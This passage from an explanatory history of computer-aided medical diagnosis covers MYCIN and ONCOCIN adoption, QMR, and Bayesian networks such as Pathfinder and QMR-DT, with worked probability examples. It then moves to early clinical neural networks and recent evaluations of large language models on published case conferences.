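The doctors wanted to see a program's reasons but did not insist that it always be right. This result pleased MYCIN's builders, who had long believed that doctors rejected the statistical programs mainly because those programs could not explain their advice. But it does not prove them right. MYCIN could explain its advice and still went unused, and its builders acknowledge that only a controlled study in a clinic could have shown whether explanations made a difference.

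The third part asked about 17 possible effects on medicine, nearly all of them bad. On average, the doctors thought only three were likely: more government control over their practices, patients blaming the program for errors, and higher costs. They were evenly divided on threats to privacy. They thought it somewhat unlikely that consultation programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems or threaten doctors' self-image, and quite unlikely that they would reduce the need for specialists. They thought it least likely that the programs would waste doctors' time.

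That last answer is odd, given that a consultation with MYCIN could take an hour. The doctors were most likely rating programs they imagined, since few of them could have used one and 46 percent had no experience with computers at all. The low rating for "little effort" is doubtful for the same reason, because people who have never had to answer 43 questions at a slow terminal may not think to complain about it.

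The doctors surveyed were also more receptive than the profession as a whole. More than half had signed up for a course on the subject, and nearly all had some connection with Stanford. Expectations were lower among doctors in private practice than among academics, and lower among those with little computer experience than among those with a lot. Teach and Shortliffe write that there is no reason to expect a national survey to give markedly different results, but an earlier footnote, in which they admit that they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country, is more convincing.

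Half of the people who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They demanded more of consultation programs than before, but their expectations had hardly changed, so teaching doctors about computers would probably not have been enough to win over the skeptics.

A survey of this kind records opinions rather than behavior, though *Why doctors don't use computers* provides some evidence that the two are connected. It compared practicing physicians, residents and medical students, and found that physicians' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital information system. But doctors used that system for hospital data, and they might have felt differently about a program that recommended treatment.

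### ONCOCIN in the cancer clinic

Shortliffe's group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, for Stanford's cancer clinic, where doctors already had to fill in a form. Many patients there were in chemotherapy studies, and each study had a long written plan called a protocol. At every visit the doctor recorded test results and side effects on the form, a paper flow sheet, and used the protocol to work out the next doses. The protocols also supplied much of the program's knowledge base, although cancer specialists had to add rules for unusual situations.

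Design began in July 1979, and one of the first tasks was to study how information moved through the clinic. The programmers showed mock-ups to people who knew little about computers, changed them and showed them again. The clinic began limited use in May 1981. A visit went as follows:

1. In the morning the computer printed a summary for each patient, with the diagnosis, the expected chemotherapy and any recent abnormal results, and staff attached it to the chart.
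2. After examining the patient, the doctor went to a terminal whose screen looked like the paper flow sheet, with earlier visits in columns beside the new one.
3. She entered the findings in any order on a special pad of 21 keys. The number keys followed the layout of a push-button telephone, and others had labels such as "Next Blank". She could leave most entries empty, but not the white cell count, the platelet count or recent radiation treatment.
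4. While she typed, a program called the Interviewer passed the data to another called the Reasoner, which applied the rules. The recommended treatment was usually ready when she finished.
5. She accepted or changed the treatment and the suggested tests.
6. One printer produced a progress note for her to check and sign, and another, at the front desk, printed the tests to order and the date of the next visit.

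Doctors using ONCOCIN filled in a form at the terminal. This took five to seven minutes and replaced the paper form, so it added little or no work. Half an hour of training was enough. ONCOCIN reasoned forwards from whatever the doctor entered, and the form meant it did not have to interpret sentences.

The builders still misjudged some of the doctors' needs. At first, if the Reasoner needed a fact that was not on the flow sheet, the program interrupted the doctor with a question. This irritated the doctors, so the group moved such questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. The program also required a justification for every small change of dose, even when the doctor had only chosen a more convenient size of pill. The specialists then set a range for each drug within which doctors could change the dose without explanation. Users had requested the printed progress note,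 which saved them from dictating one, and the builders report that it immediately made the system more attractive.

ONCOCIN shows that doctors would use an expert system in a working clinic, but it covered only some of the clinic's protocols and patients, and its builders described it as "still an exception to the daily routine". A full-time data manager trained the doctors, kept the records current and was on hand whenever the system ran. ONCOCIN also differed from MYCIN in its speed, its screen, its subject and the amount of help available, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

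### From INTERNIST-1 to a reference tool

In Pittsburgh, Miller and Myers kept INTERNIST-1's knowledge base but changed what doctors could do with it. Miller had been printing the whole knowledge base, several hundred pages, for Myers every month. When he got an IBM personal computer, he wrote programs to display it on the screen and sort it in different ways. A more powerful computer let him add diagnostic functions, and the result was Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Fred Masarie, who had trained as a surgeon for two years, volunteered for the project and soon shared the programming equally with Miller.

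In 1990 the two men published an article on the demise of the model they called the "Greek Oracle". Such a program takes a complete description of a case, carries out the investigation and announces the diagnoses, as INTERNIST-1 did. Miller's main objection is that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. They usually need help with one part of it, but an oracle makes them spend an hour or more on the whole case. He also argues that diagnosis depends on the patient's life before the illness, how the illness has affected it and how the patient understands the illness, which a doctor may learn only over a long time. He therefore considers the doctor more important than the program when the two work together. Ralph Engle of Cornell had suggested something similar at the Rutgers workshop, asking researchers to find out which parts of thinking suited people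 and which suited computers.

QMR answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up the findings in a disease, or ask which diseases resemble gout. She could enter a diagnosis she suspected and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were absent and what to check next. She could also enter a few findings together. For fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood, QMR listed 135 possibilities, beginning with an infection of the heart's lining. The list included combinations, such as rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications, and the doctor decided which to pursue. Doctors could still run a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

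One weakness in the case against the oracle is that a doctor who asks QMR about the wrong disease gets a correct but useless answer. Myers had begun the project because busy doctors often fail to think of a rare disease. The function that searched from a few findings reduced this problem because it could bring up diseases the doctor had not considered, but it could not help a doctor who saw no reason to consult the program.

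Masarie left the university in 1990 to start a company that sold QMR, and First Databank, part of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and QMR is no longer on the market. Miller hypothesizes that buyers got too little training. Before QMR went on sale, his team had given free copies to doctors who attended a course of three half-days at the American College of Physicians. Even very capable doctors could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture and had to practice on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Another possible explanation is that QMR was still a standalone system, so even a doctor who had learned to use it well had to enter every finding by hand.

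### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The explanation based on time and retyping has the most support. MYCIN's builders recorded how long a consultation took within a few years of the work, and doctors did use ONCOCIN, which took a few minutes and replaced another task. McDonald's reminders, which came straight from a computer record, changed what doctors did in controlled trials. But these programs gave simpler or narrower advice than MYCIN, so time and retyping may not be the only reasons for the difference. Manual entry also didn't always prevent doctors from using a program. The Leeds program required it, and more than 250 doctors took part in the British trial.

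Keeping the programs' knowledge current was also a well-documented burden. After work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, a new generation of cephalosporins changed the treatment of several common infections, and within five years its advice on drugs was out of date. INTERNIST-1 and QMR aged more slowly because they dealt with diagnosis. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 percent of the known findings in a typical disease change each year, while the best treatments change within a few years. But with more than 500 diseases and about 85 findings in each, that still means roughly 400 to 1,300 changes a year. By 2010 the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years of work. In 2019 Kulikowski named this burden and doctors' lack of time as factors in the failure of expert systems to enter practice. Upkeep might lead a hospital to abandon a program after some years, or hesitate to buy one, but it cannot explain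 why MYCIN never reached the wards while its knowledge was fresh.

Narrow scope is a weaker explanation. MYCIN's builders wanted to add other infections before releasing it, and a doctor would not want a separate program for every organ. But INTERNIST-1 covered most of internal medicine and doctors did not adopt it either, while ONCOCIN covered only a few cancers and had regular users.

MYCIN's builders also suspected that most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and would not seek advice. They had good evidence that doctors often chose badly, but only an impression that doctors did not realize it. The impression is plausible, and HELP's designers had reached a similar view.

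Legal fears and distrust are the explanations with the least evidence. Yamamoto's warning about hostility was one man's remark on a panel, and the Stanford survey found little sign that doctors feared for their jobs or prestige. It did find some worry that patients would blame the computer for errors, but the average doctor did not expect serious legal trouble. A doctor who had followed a program's advice and harmed a patient might have answered differently, but in 1980 hardly any doctor had had the chance to follow such advice.

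## How did Bayesian networks bring probability back?

In the 1970s, most AI researchers gave up on probability for medical programs because they saw only two ways to use it. They could assume that all findings were conditionally independent, as most programs of the 1960s had, or they could obtain a probability for every combination of diseases and findings (Heckerman, *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, 1991). The assumption was often wrong, and no specialist could supply so many numbers.

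A Bayesian network lies between the two extremes. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those variables' values. The builder draws arrows only for direct dependencies, so the network needs far fewer numbers than a full list of combinations. In 1981, the decision analysts Howard and Matheson published a closely related diagram, the influence diagram, which also includes decisions and the value of their outcomes.

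### Two causes of one shadow

The woman with a fever and a cough had a shadow on her chest X-ray, which pneumonia or heart failure could have caused. Heart failure also makes the ankles swell. A network for these four variables has three arrows: from pneumonia to the shadow, from heart failure to the shadow, and from heart failure to swollen ankles. It needs these tables (all the figures are invented):

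| Variable | Direct influences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | None | 5% |
| Heart failure | None | 10% |
| Swollen ankles | Heart failure | 80% with heart failure, 20% without |
| Shadow | Pneumonia and heart failure | 95% with both, 90% with pneumonia only, 55% with heart failure only, 5% with neither |

That makes eight numbers, compared with 15 for a full list of combinations. The gap widens quickly as a network grows. Pneumonia and heart failure have no arrow between them, so in this network neither makes the other more likely. Swollen ankles and the shadow are related only because heart failure can cause both.

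To find the probability of pneumonia, one can count what the tables imply for 100,000 patients:

| Diseases | Patients | With a shadow | With a shadow and swollen ankles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85,500 | 4,275 | 855 |
| Pneumonia only | 4,500 | 4,050 | 810 |
| Heart failure only | 9,500 | 5,225 | 4,180 |
| Both | 500 | 475 | 380 |
| Total | 100,000 | 14,025 | 6,225 |

Of the patients with a shadow, 4,050 + 475 = 4,525, or 32 percent, have pneumonia. If the doctor then notices swollen ankles, the probability of pneumonia falls to 1,190 ÷ 6,225, or 19 percent, and the probability of heart failure rises from 41 to 73 percent. Heart failure now accounts for the shadow, so there is less reason to suspect pneumonia. Researchers call this effect "explaining away".

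Without the X-ray, swollen ankles would not change the probability of pneumonia, which would stay at 5 percent. A program that considered only pneumonia and assumed independent findings would therefore ignore the ankles and leave the probability at 32 percent. Rules like MYCIN's also handled such cases badly, as Heckerman and Horvitz showed with an example about a burglar alarm and an earthquake, which they took from Kim and Pearl.

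The pattern is common in medicine. *Construction of a Bayesian Network for Mammographic Diagnosis of Breast Cancer* (Kahn, Roberts and colleagues, 1997) describes an example in MammoNet, a program for interpreting breast X-rays. Distorted tissue can be a sign of cancer, but an earlier biopsy can also distort it. A record of a biopsy therefore makes the distortion weaker evidence of cancer.

### Pearl's belief propagation

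Counting every combination is easy with two diseases, but each extra disease doubles the number of rows. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method called belief propagation that avoids this in many networks. Each variable combines the evidence from its neighbors with its own table and passes the result along the next arrow, in either direction. For the woman with swollen ankles, it works as follows:

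1. Swollen ankles are four times as common with heart failure as without it. The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 9, so they become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31 percent.
2. The calculation for the shadow uses this 31 percent in place of the original 10. A shadow then has a probability of 9/13 × 0.9 + 4/13 × 0.95 = 0.915 if she has pneumonia, and 9/13 × 0.05 + 4/13 × 0.55 = 0.204 if she doesn't.
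3. The shadow is therefore about 4.5 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The prior odds of pneumonia are 1 to 19, so they become 4.5 to 19, which again gives 19 percent.

No step requires listing every combination of diseases and findings. The method gives exact answers when only one path connects any two variables. If several paths connect them, the same evidence can arrive by more than one path, and the program may count it twice.

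### NESTOR and the missing numbers

Gregory Cooper built one of the first medical programs of this kind, NESTOR, for his 1984 thesis at Stanford. It dealt with disorders that raise blood calcium. NESTOR used causal links to determine which findings depended on each other, and then followed the rules of probability. CASNET had also used causal links, passing weights along them, but Cooper objected that its results were not necessarily the probabilities of the diagnoses. *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming* describes an extended version of NESTOR.

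For each possible diagnosis, NESTOR traced the links back from the patient's findings, through any internal states, to the disease. Cooper's small example has two findings and two unobserved states, each either present or absent. For each of the four combinations of states, the program multiplied the probabilities along the links, then added the four products. The sum, about 0.17, was the probability that a patient with the disease would have both findings. Multiplying it by the disease's prior probability of 0.1 gave a score of about 0.017, which the program could compare with the scores of other diagnoses.

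Often some of the necessary numbers did not exist. Suppose a disease produces one finding in 60 percent of patients and another in 50 percent, but nobody knows how often they occur together. They can occur together in at most 50 percent of patients, and must do so in at least 10 percent, because 60 and 50 add up to 110. Assuming independence would give 30 percent. If the builder did not want to make that assumption, NESTOR used the whole range from 10 to 50 percent. It found such limits by linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest and lowest values that a set of conditions allows.

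Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise figure based on a guess, but the range can be too wide to be useful. Cooper accepted that when the ranges for two diagnoses overlapped, the program could not determine which was more likely.

### Pathfinder's thousands of probabilities

Shortliffe, who wrote the foreword to Heckerman's book, had been bothered that most work on Bayesian networks was theoretical. He wanted to see a large program that worked. Heckerman's answer was Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. The project began in 1983, with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani of the University of Southern California as its expert. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 tissue and patient features.

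Lymph node diseases are hard to diagnose. Studies had found that nonspecialists' diagnoses disagreed with experts' as much as half the time. A doctor who mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis may leave it untreated, while the reverse mistake leads to painful treatment for a cancer the patient does not have.

In one session, the user reported three facts about the follicles (round clusters of cells in the node), including that they filled more than 90 percent of the area. Pathfinder revised the probabilities after each entry. When the user asked what to look for next, it compared the value of each remaining feature with the cost of observing it, as Gorry's program had done with tests. It recommended looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The user reported that they were prominent, which left only the early phase of AIDS on the list.

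The first versions wrongly assumed that all features were independent once one knew the disease. In some diseases, for example, plentiful follicles make it much more likely that the channels between them have been destroyed. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried and failed to draw a network with these dependencies, because Nathwani was uncomfortable judging some of them across so many diseases at once.

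Heckerman then developed the similarity network, which breaks the task into comparisons between two diseases. He illustrates it with five causes of a sore throat:

1. The expert links diseases that are easily confused, such as strep throat and a viral throat infection. Four links are enough to connect all five diseases.
2. For each linked pair, he imagines that the patient has one of the two diseases and draws a small network of the findings that help to tell them apart. In the network for strep throat and a viral infection, pus on the tonsils depends on whether the disease affects one tonsil, both or neither.
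3. The computer merges the small networks. Any finding or arrow that appears in one of them goes into the full network.

Nathwani and Heckerman used this method to build the diagram for the whole of Pathfinder in about 40 hours. The diagram still needed about 75,000 probabilities. Heckerman reduced this number to 14,000 by having the expert sort the diseases into groups for each feature. If a feature is equally common in 20 diseases, the expert can give its probabilities once instead of 20 times.

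Fourteen thousand judgments is still a lot to ask of one specialist, but Nathwani only had to estimate how often a disease produces a feature. That is easier than judging how strongly a feature suggests a disease, as MYCIN's specialists had to do.

Heckerman compared the new version, Pathfinder IV, with Pathfinder III, which assumed independence, using an expert's ratings of their diagnoses and a measure of how much their errors would harm patients. Pathfinder IV was more accurate, and Heckerman judged the gain well worth the extra work. The comparison is good evidence that dependencies between findings matter in this field. It is weaker evidence of how well Pathfinder would serve other pathologists, because Nathwani both supplied the system's knowledge and took part in the evaluation. In another study, Heckerman found that the even stronger independence assumptions behind certainty factors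 could make an expert system significantly less accurate.

Pathfinder could calculate which diagnosis would do a typical patient the least harm if it proved wrong. But Heckerman did not let it choose a diagnosis when several diseases remained possible, because patients feel differently about the risks. He hoped pathologists would instead report their uncertainty to the patient's doctor as probabilities.

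### QMR-DT and the noisy-OR formula

Pathfinder assumed that a patient had one disease at a time, which was reasonable because two diseases almost never occur in the same part of a lymph node. Patients in general internal medicine often have several. To handle this, a group at Stanford and Pittsburgh, which included Heckerman and Cooper, turned INTERNIST-1's knowledge base into a Bayesian network. They called it QMR-DT, after QMR (INTERNIST-1's successor) and decision theory. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes a network with 534 diseases on one level, 4,040 findings below them and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings.

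The average finding therefore has about ten possible causes, and a full table for ten causes has 1,024 entries. The group needed only ten numbers because it assumed that each disease produces a finding by its own mechanism, regardless of the others. The finding is then absent only if every disease the patient has fails to produce it. Researchers call the resulting formula a noisy-OR:

P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ...

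Here p₁ is the probability that the first disease alone produces the finding, p₂ is the same for the second, and so on. If one disease produces a finding in 80 percent of patients and another in 50 percent, a patient with both has the finding with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

A finding can also occur without any of the 534 diseases, for instance because a laboratory test is wrong. The group therefore added a "leak" to each finding, which acts as an extra cause that is always present. With a leak of 0.1, the patient's probability of having the finding becomes 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.91. The group estimated the leaks from INTERNIST-1's import numbers, since a finding that doctors can safely ignore often occurs without an important disease. The largest leak, about 0.15, was for a rapid heartbeat.

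The noisy-OR suits some findings better than others. Colon cancer and diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel, damage the bowel in separate ways, and either can put blood in the stool. But a cancer of plasma cells and an overactive parathyroid gland both weaken the muscles by raising blood calcium, so their effects are not separate. Shwe and colleagues also knew that diseases are not independent and that their network wrongly treated a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack. They planned to test the simple version first and then correct the assumptions that mattered most.

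### Why exact calculation became too slow

A patient could have any combination of the 534 diseases, so applying Bayes' theorem directly meant considering 2⁵³⁴ combinations. In *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, first published in 1990, Shwe and Cooper (2013) estimated that this would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years on a computer that did 100 billion multiplications a second, far more than the supercomputers of the time could do. Belief propagation did not solve the problem either, because the network had many paths between its variables. Cooper had also proved that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast for all of them would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems for which none is known.

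Heckerman found a partial solution, which he called quickscore. The algorithm, described in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013, first published in 1989), handles absent findings easily because the noisy-OR lets the program deal with one disease at a time and multiply the results. For a finding that is present, it uses 1 minus the probability that the finding is absent, which splits the calculation into two parts. Each further finding that is present doubles the number of parts.

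Nine such findings give 512 parts, which a Macintosh II could usually calculate in less than a minute. At that rate, 20 findings could take about 34 hours. Heckerman tried the method on 400 cases from the QMR team's library, and only a quarter of them took 15 minutes or less. The method was therefore too slow for the patients who most needed a consultation, since difficult cases often have many findings. The two clinicopathological cases that Shwe and Cooper used had 50 and 51 findings present.

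The group therefore approximated the probabilities by random sampling. The computer repeatedly picked a set of diseases and weighted it by how probable the patient's findings would be with those diseases. A disease that appeared in many heavily weighted sets got a high probability. The estimates improved with more samples, and the program increasingly sampled diseases that had already looked likely.

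Shwe and Cooper ran the program for 64 hours on each of the two cases. In one, it ranked the three correct diseases first, second and third. In the other, it ranked the five correct diseases 2nd, 4th, 19th, 61st and 211th. It put the primary form of high blood pressure in the lungs first, but the patient had the secondary form, which results from another disease. The network had no links between diseases that could have indicated the secondary form.

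### QMR-DT against QMR

In the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) compared the network with QMR on 23 teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. None of these cases had previously been used with any of the methods, and each patient had only one disease. The group also tested the same probabilities with the old form of Bayes' theorem, which assumes a single disease.

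| Method | Correct disease ranked first | In the top five | In the top 20 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMR | 11 | 21 | 22 | 5 to 20 seconds |
| QMR-DT with sampling | 12 | 18 | 20 | 94 minutes on average |
| Bayes' theorem, one disease only | 13 | 20 | 23 | 3 seconds on average |

The differences in ranking were not statistically significant. QMR ran on a different computer, but that cannot explain the difference between seconds and an hour and a half. Every patient had only one disease, as the simplest method assumes, so the cases favored that method. With these cases, QMR-DT could not show its main advantage, and QMR could not work with a doctor in the way its builders intended.

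Middleton and colleagues then changed parts of the network to see which numbers mattered. Giving every disease the same prior probability made little difference, perhaps because the findings in these cases were strong evidence or because the original priors were poor. Giving every finding the same tiny leak made the results significantly worse, reducing the number of correct diseases in the top five from 18 to 14. With such a small leak, a disease has to explain every finding, so an unimportant finding can easily distort the diagnosis.

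QMR-DT's clearer advantage over the scores it replaced was that its numbers had a definite meaning and its builders could state exactly what they had assumed. The results above don't show that it diagnosed better. Other researchers could also use it to test faster methods, as *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) does with a different kind of approximation.

### Where the probabilities came from

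"Bayesian" described how these programs calculated and did not imply that they had learned from patient data. Nathwani supplied Pathfinder's probabilities from his own experience. For QMR-DT, Randolph Miller converted INTERNIST-1's five frequency numbers into probabilities of 2.5, 20, 50, 80 and 98.5 percent, so every finding with a frequency of 4 received the same 80 percent. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) describes a similar conversion of another knowledge base, CPCS.

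To fill some of the gaps, QMR-DT took its priors from the records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, although only about 60 percent of its disease names closely matched those in the records. The program gave one man no chance of having primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, although that was the correct diagnosis. The records listed 3,000 patients with the disease, and all appeared to be women because the number of men was too small to report. No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, so the group had to correct the figure by hand.

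Kahn and colleagues took most of MammoNet's probabilities from published studies, and an expert in breast X-rays estimated the rest. They tested it on 77 cases, 25 of them cancers, from an atlas and a teaching collection. With any probability of at least 15 percent counted as a warning, it caught 23 of the cancers and gave false alarms in 6 of the other 52 cases. About a third of these women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, so the result is a poor guide to how many healthy women the program would alarm.

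The builders expected to rely more on data later. Shwe and colleagues proposed starting with experts' estimates of how common each disease was and updating them as a hospital collected its own cases. Heckerman thought data could also correct an expert who had wrongly judged two findings to be independent.

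## How did medical programs come to learn from data instead of from experts?

A neural network learns how strongly each finding points to a disease, so a specialist doesn't have to judge this. It consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit affects the next. The program starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them by working through cases whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed.

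### One correction to the weights

The simplest network has a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose it has to recognize heart attacks from three findings, each entered as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The starting weights are 0.2 for a changed electrocardiogram, 0.1 for pain that spreads to the arm and 0.3 for an earlier heart attack. (All the figures are invented.) The first patient has the first two findings but no earlier heart attack, and tests confirm that he is having a heart attack now.

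1. The output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. It should be 1, so the error is 0.7.
2. Each weight changes by a small fraction of the error, here a tenth, multiplied by the input. The two findings that are present gain 0.07 each, which gives 0.27 and 0.17. The third input was 0, so its weight stays at 0.3.
3. With the new weights, the same patient would get 0.44, which is closer to 1.

The next patient has arm pain and an earlier heart attack, but is not having a heart attack now. The output is 0.17 + 0.3 = 0.47 and should be 0, so both weights fall by 0.047. Over many cases, findings that help predict heart attacks gain weight and the others lose it.

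Brodman's 1959 program set each symptom's weight separately, so it counted overlapping symptoms twice. A neural network adjusts all its weights together, using the error in their combined result. If two signs always occur together, their weights stop growing once their sum gives the right answer.

### One swollen leg or two

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neurons in 1943, but these had fixed weights and could not learn. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Avanzo, Stancanello and colleagues, 2024) traces learning by correction to the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built to classify simple camera images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that a single-layer network of such units cannot learn certain patterns, however many examples it gets.

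For example, one swollen leg suggests a blood clot in that leg, while two swollen legs more often suggest heart failure. A unit for detecting clots should therefore respond when either leg is swollen, but not when both are. It responds when the weights for the swollen legs add up to more than a threshold, which has to be above zero because the unit should not respond to a patient with no swelling. Each leg's weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so the two together exceed it by even more, and no choice of weights can make the unit respond to one swollen leg but not to two.

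Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose each leg has a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the extra unit responds only when both legs are swollen, contributing −2. One swollen leg then gives a total of 1, which is above the threshold, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it. But the simple correction rule needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts, and patients' records show only whether there was a clot, not what the middle unit should have done.

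Avanzo and colleagues report that interest and funding fell after Minsky and Papert's book and did not recover until the early 1980s. The book was probably not the only cause, as Kulikowski also blames other promises that AI researchers had failed to keep, such as automatic translation. Ivakhnenko and Lapa had published a network with several layers in 1965, before the book, but an efficient way to train such networks did not come into use until the mid-1980s. This method, backpropagation, starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

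Backpropagation worked poorly in networks with many layers because the correction could shrink or grow at each layer. If it halves with each layer, it is about a thousandth of its original size after ten. Interest fell again in the 1990s, but by then doctors had begun trying small networks on their own patients.

### Heart attacks, lung clots and chest X-rays

Emergency doctors must often decide whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. In *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, William Baxt (1990) trained a neural network to make this decision, using the records of 356 patients, 120 of whom had had a heart attack. He trained it on a randomly chosen half of the patients with heart attacks and half of those without, then tested it on the others. It correctly identified 92 percent of the patients with heart attacks and 96 percent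 of those without. When he excluded patients whose electrocardiograms already showed a heart attack, it still identified 80 percent of the remaining heart attacks.

The 80 percent figure is more interesting because doctors need the most help when the electrocardiogram is unclear. Baxt considered his results substantially better than any reported for doctors or other methods, but those reports concerned other patients. His test group also included only 60 heart attacks, so a result of 92 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 97 percent. In a later study that supports the high figure, a network found 121 of 128 heart attacks even though some of the data it needed were missing (Baxt, Shofer and colleagues, 2002, *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*).

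*Acute pulmonary embolism* describes a network for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The network used findings from the lung scans of 1,064 patients, 383 of whom had a clot. The researchers tested it by the "jackknife" method, which usually means training the network on every patient except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for every patient. The method makes good use of scarce cases, but it tests the network only on patients from the same collection it was trained on.

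Work on chest X-rays began with a 1990 pilot study of interstitial lung disease, a group of disorders that inflame or scar the tissue around the air sacs. *Artificial neural networks (ANNs) for differential diagnosis of interstitial lung disease* (2004) reports a follow-up with 96 consecutive real cases. The network chose among 11 diseases using 10 facts about the patient and 16 findings from the X-ray. Five radiologists rated these findings for each X-ray, and the network worked from their ratings rather than the image itself. A network of this kind therefore still depended on specialists' judgment, even though it had learned its weights from data.

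Heart scans from nuclear medicine were an exception. At only 64 by 64 pixels, they were small enough for the neural networks of the early 1990s to take the image itself as input.

### Networks compared with expert systems

Baxt's network needed the records of 356 patients, while INTERNIST-1's knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by 2010. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the network answered only one yes-or-no question. It also leaves out the work of examining each patient and confirming each diagnosis. The lung clot researchers could use 1,064 cases only because an earlier collaborative study had collected them. A network has very little to learn from when a disease has only twenty known cases, though a specialist can still write a useful rule for it.

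A neural network's answers were much harder to explain than MYCIN's. A MYCIN user could type WHY and read a rule, but a network's weights have no medical names, and one weight in a middle layer may affect the answer for every patient. Baxt had to do a separate study to find out what his network was using. *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction* (Baxt, 1994) showed that some clinical findings had a large effect in one group of patients and a different effect in another, depending on what else was true of the patient. It also showed that some of the network's decisions relied on associations that differed from accepted medical teaching. A doctor at the bedside would have no way to tell whether these associations were discoveries or accidents of the data.

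Both kinds of program had trouble at new hospitals. A third of Baxt's patients had had heart attacks, and among patients like them about 8 percent of alarms would be false. At a hypothetical hospital where only 5 percent of patients had had heart attacks, the same accuracy would make about 45 percent of the network's alarms false. MYCIN's drug advice relied on which bacteria were resistant at Stanford. A specialist could correct MYCIN by changing a few rules or figures. A hospital with a network had to collect new cases and retrain it, but did not need a specialist to work out what had changed.

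### Language models and the hospital's published cases

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The text includes medical articles and books, so the model still learns from experts' published work, without anyone entering disease profiles or conducting interviews like those that produced MYCIN's rules. A doctor can also describe a patient in ordinary sentences instead of the fixed vocabulary that made INTERNIST-1 so slow to use.

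Researchers have tested large language models on the clinicopathological cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the Pittsburgh group also used for INTERNIST-1. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the series has been a standard for testing diagnostic programs since the 1950s. In this study, OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3 percent of 143 cases. It put that diagnosis first in 52 percent, according to the medical reference service epocrates. On 70 cases used in an earlier study of GPT-4, o1-preview listed an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-4.

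INTERNIST-1 had found 58 percent of the diagnoses in its own test, which included only diseases in its knowledge base. The gap between the two percentages means little because the tests were scored differently. But the cases given to o1-preview were not selected in this way, and nobody had prepared it for these diseases.

The models may have seen the published answers during training. To check this, the researchers compared cases from before and after o1-preview's training cutoff. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8 percent of the older cases and 73.5 percent of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply that only about 34 cases were newer, so the check rules out a large effect of memorization but not a small one.

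A newer system writes out the whole argument for a diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, the doctor who introduced the conferences. For each case, the system retrieves two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000, searches about 1.6 million article summaries up to 25 times, and writes a discussion with references. For each of 31 cases, five doctors read one discussion by CaBot and one by the original expert, without being told which was which. They identified the source correctly in 26 percent of trials, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they did see a difference but often mistook the program's text for the human's. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality.

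Buckley and colleagues then gave CaBot the referral letters of 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. It named the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 cases (64 percent). But only 26 of the 72 patients had a diagnosis from a full evaluation, and CaBot named 13 of those. For the rest, the researchers compared its answer with the specialists' leading hypothesis. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot named the specific diagnosis in eight (31 percent). That is still impressive for patients who had already seen many doctors, but it is well below 64 percent.

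The published cases are also easier than real practice in one respect, because doctors have already chosen the tests and reported the results. Finding out what to look for is most of the work in these cases. When Buckley and colleagues revealed cases to OpenAI's o3 model one step at a time, its list included the correct diagnosis in 27 percent of cases after the first step and about 55 percent after the fifth.

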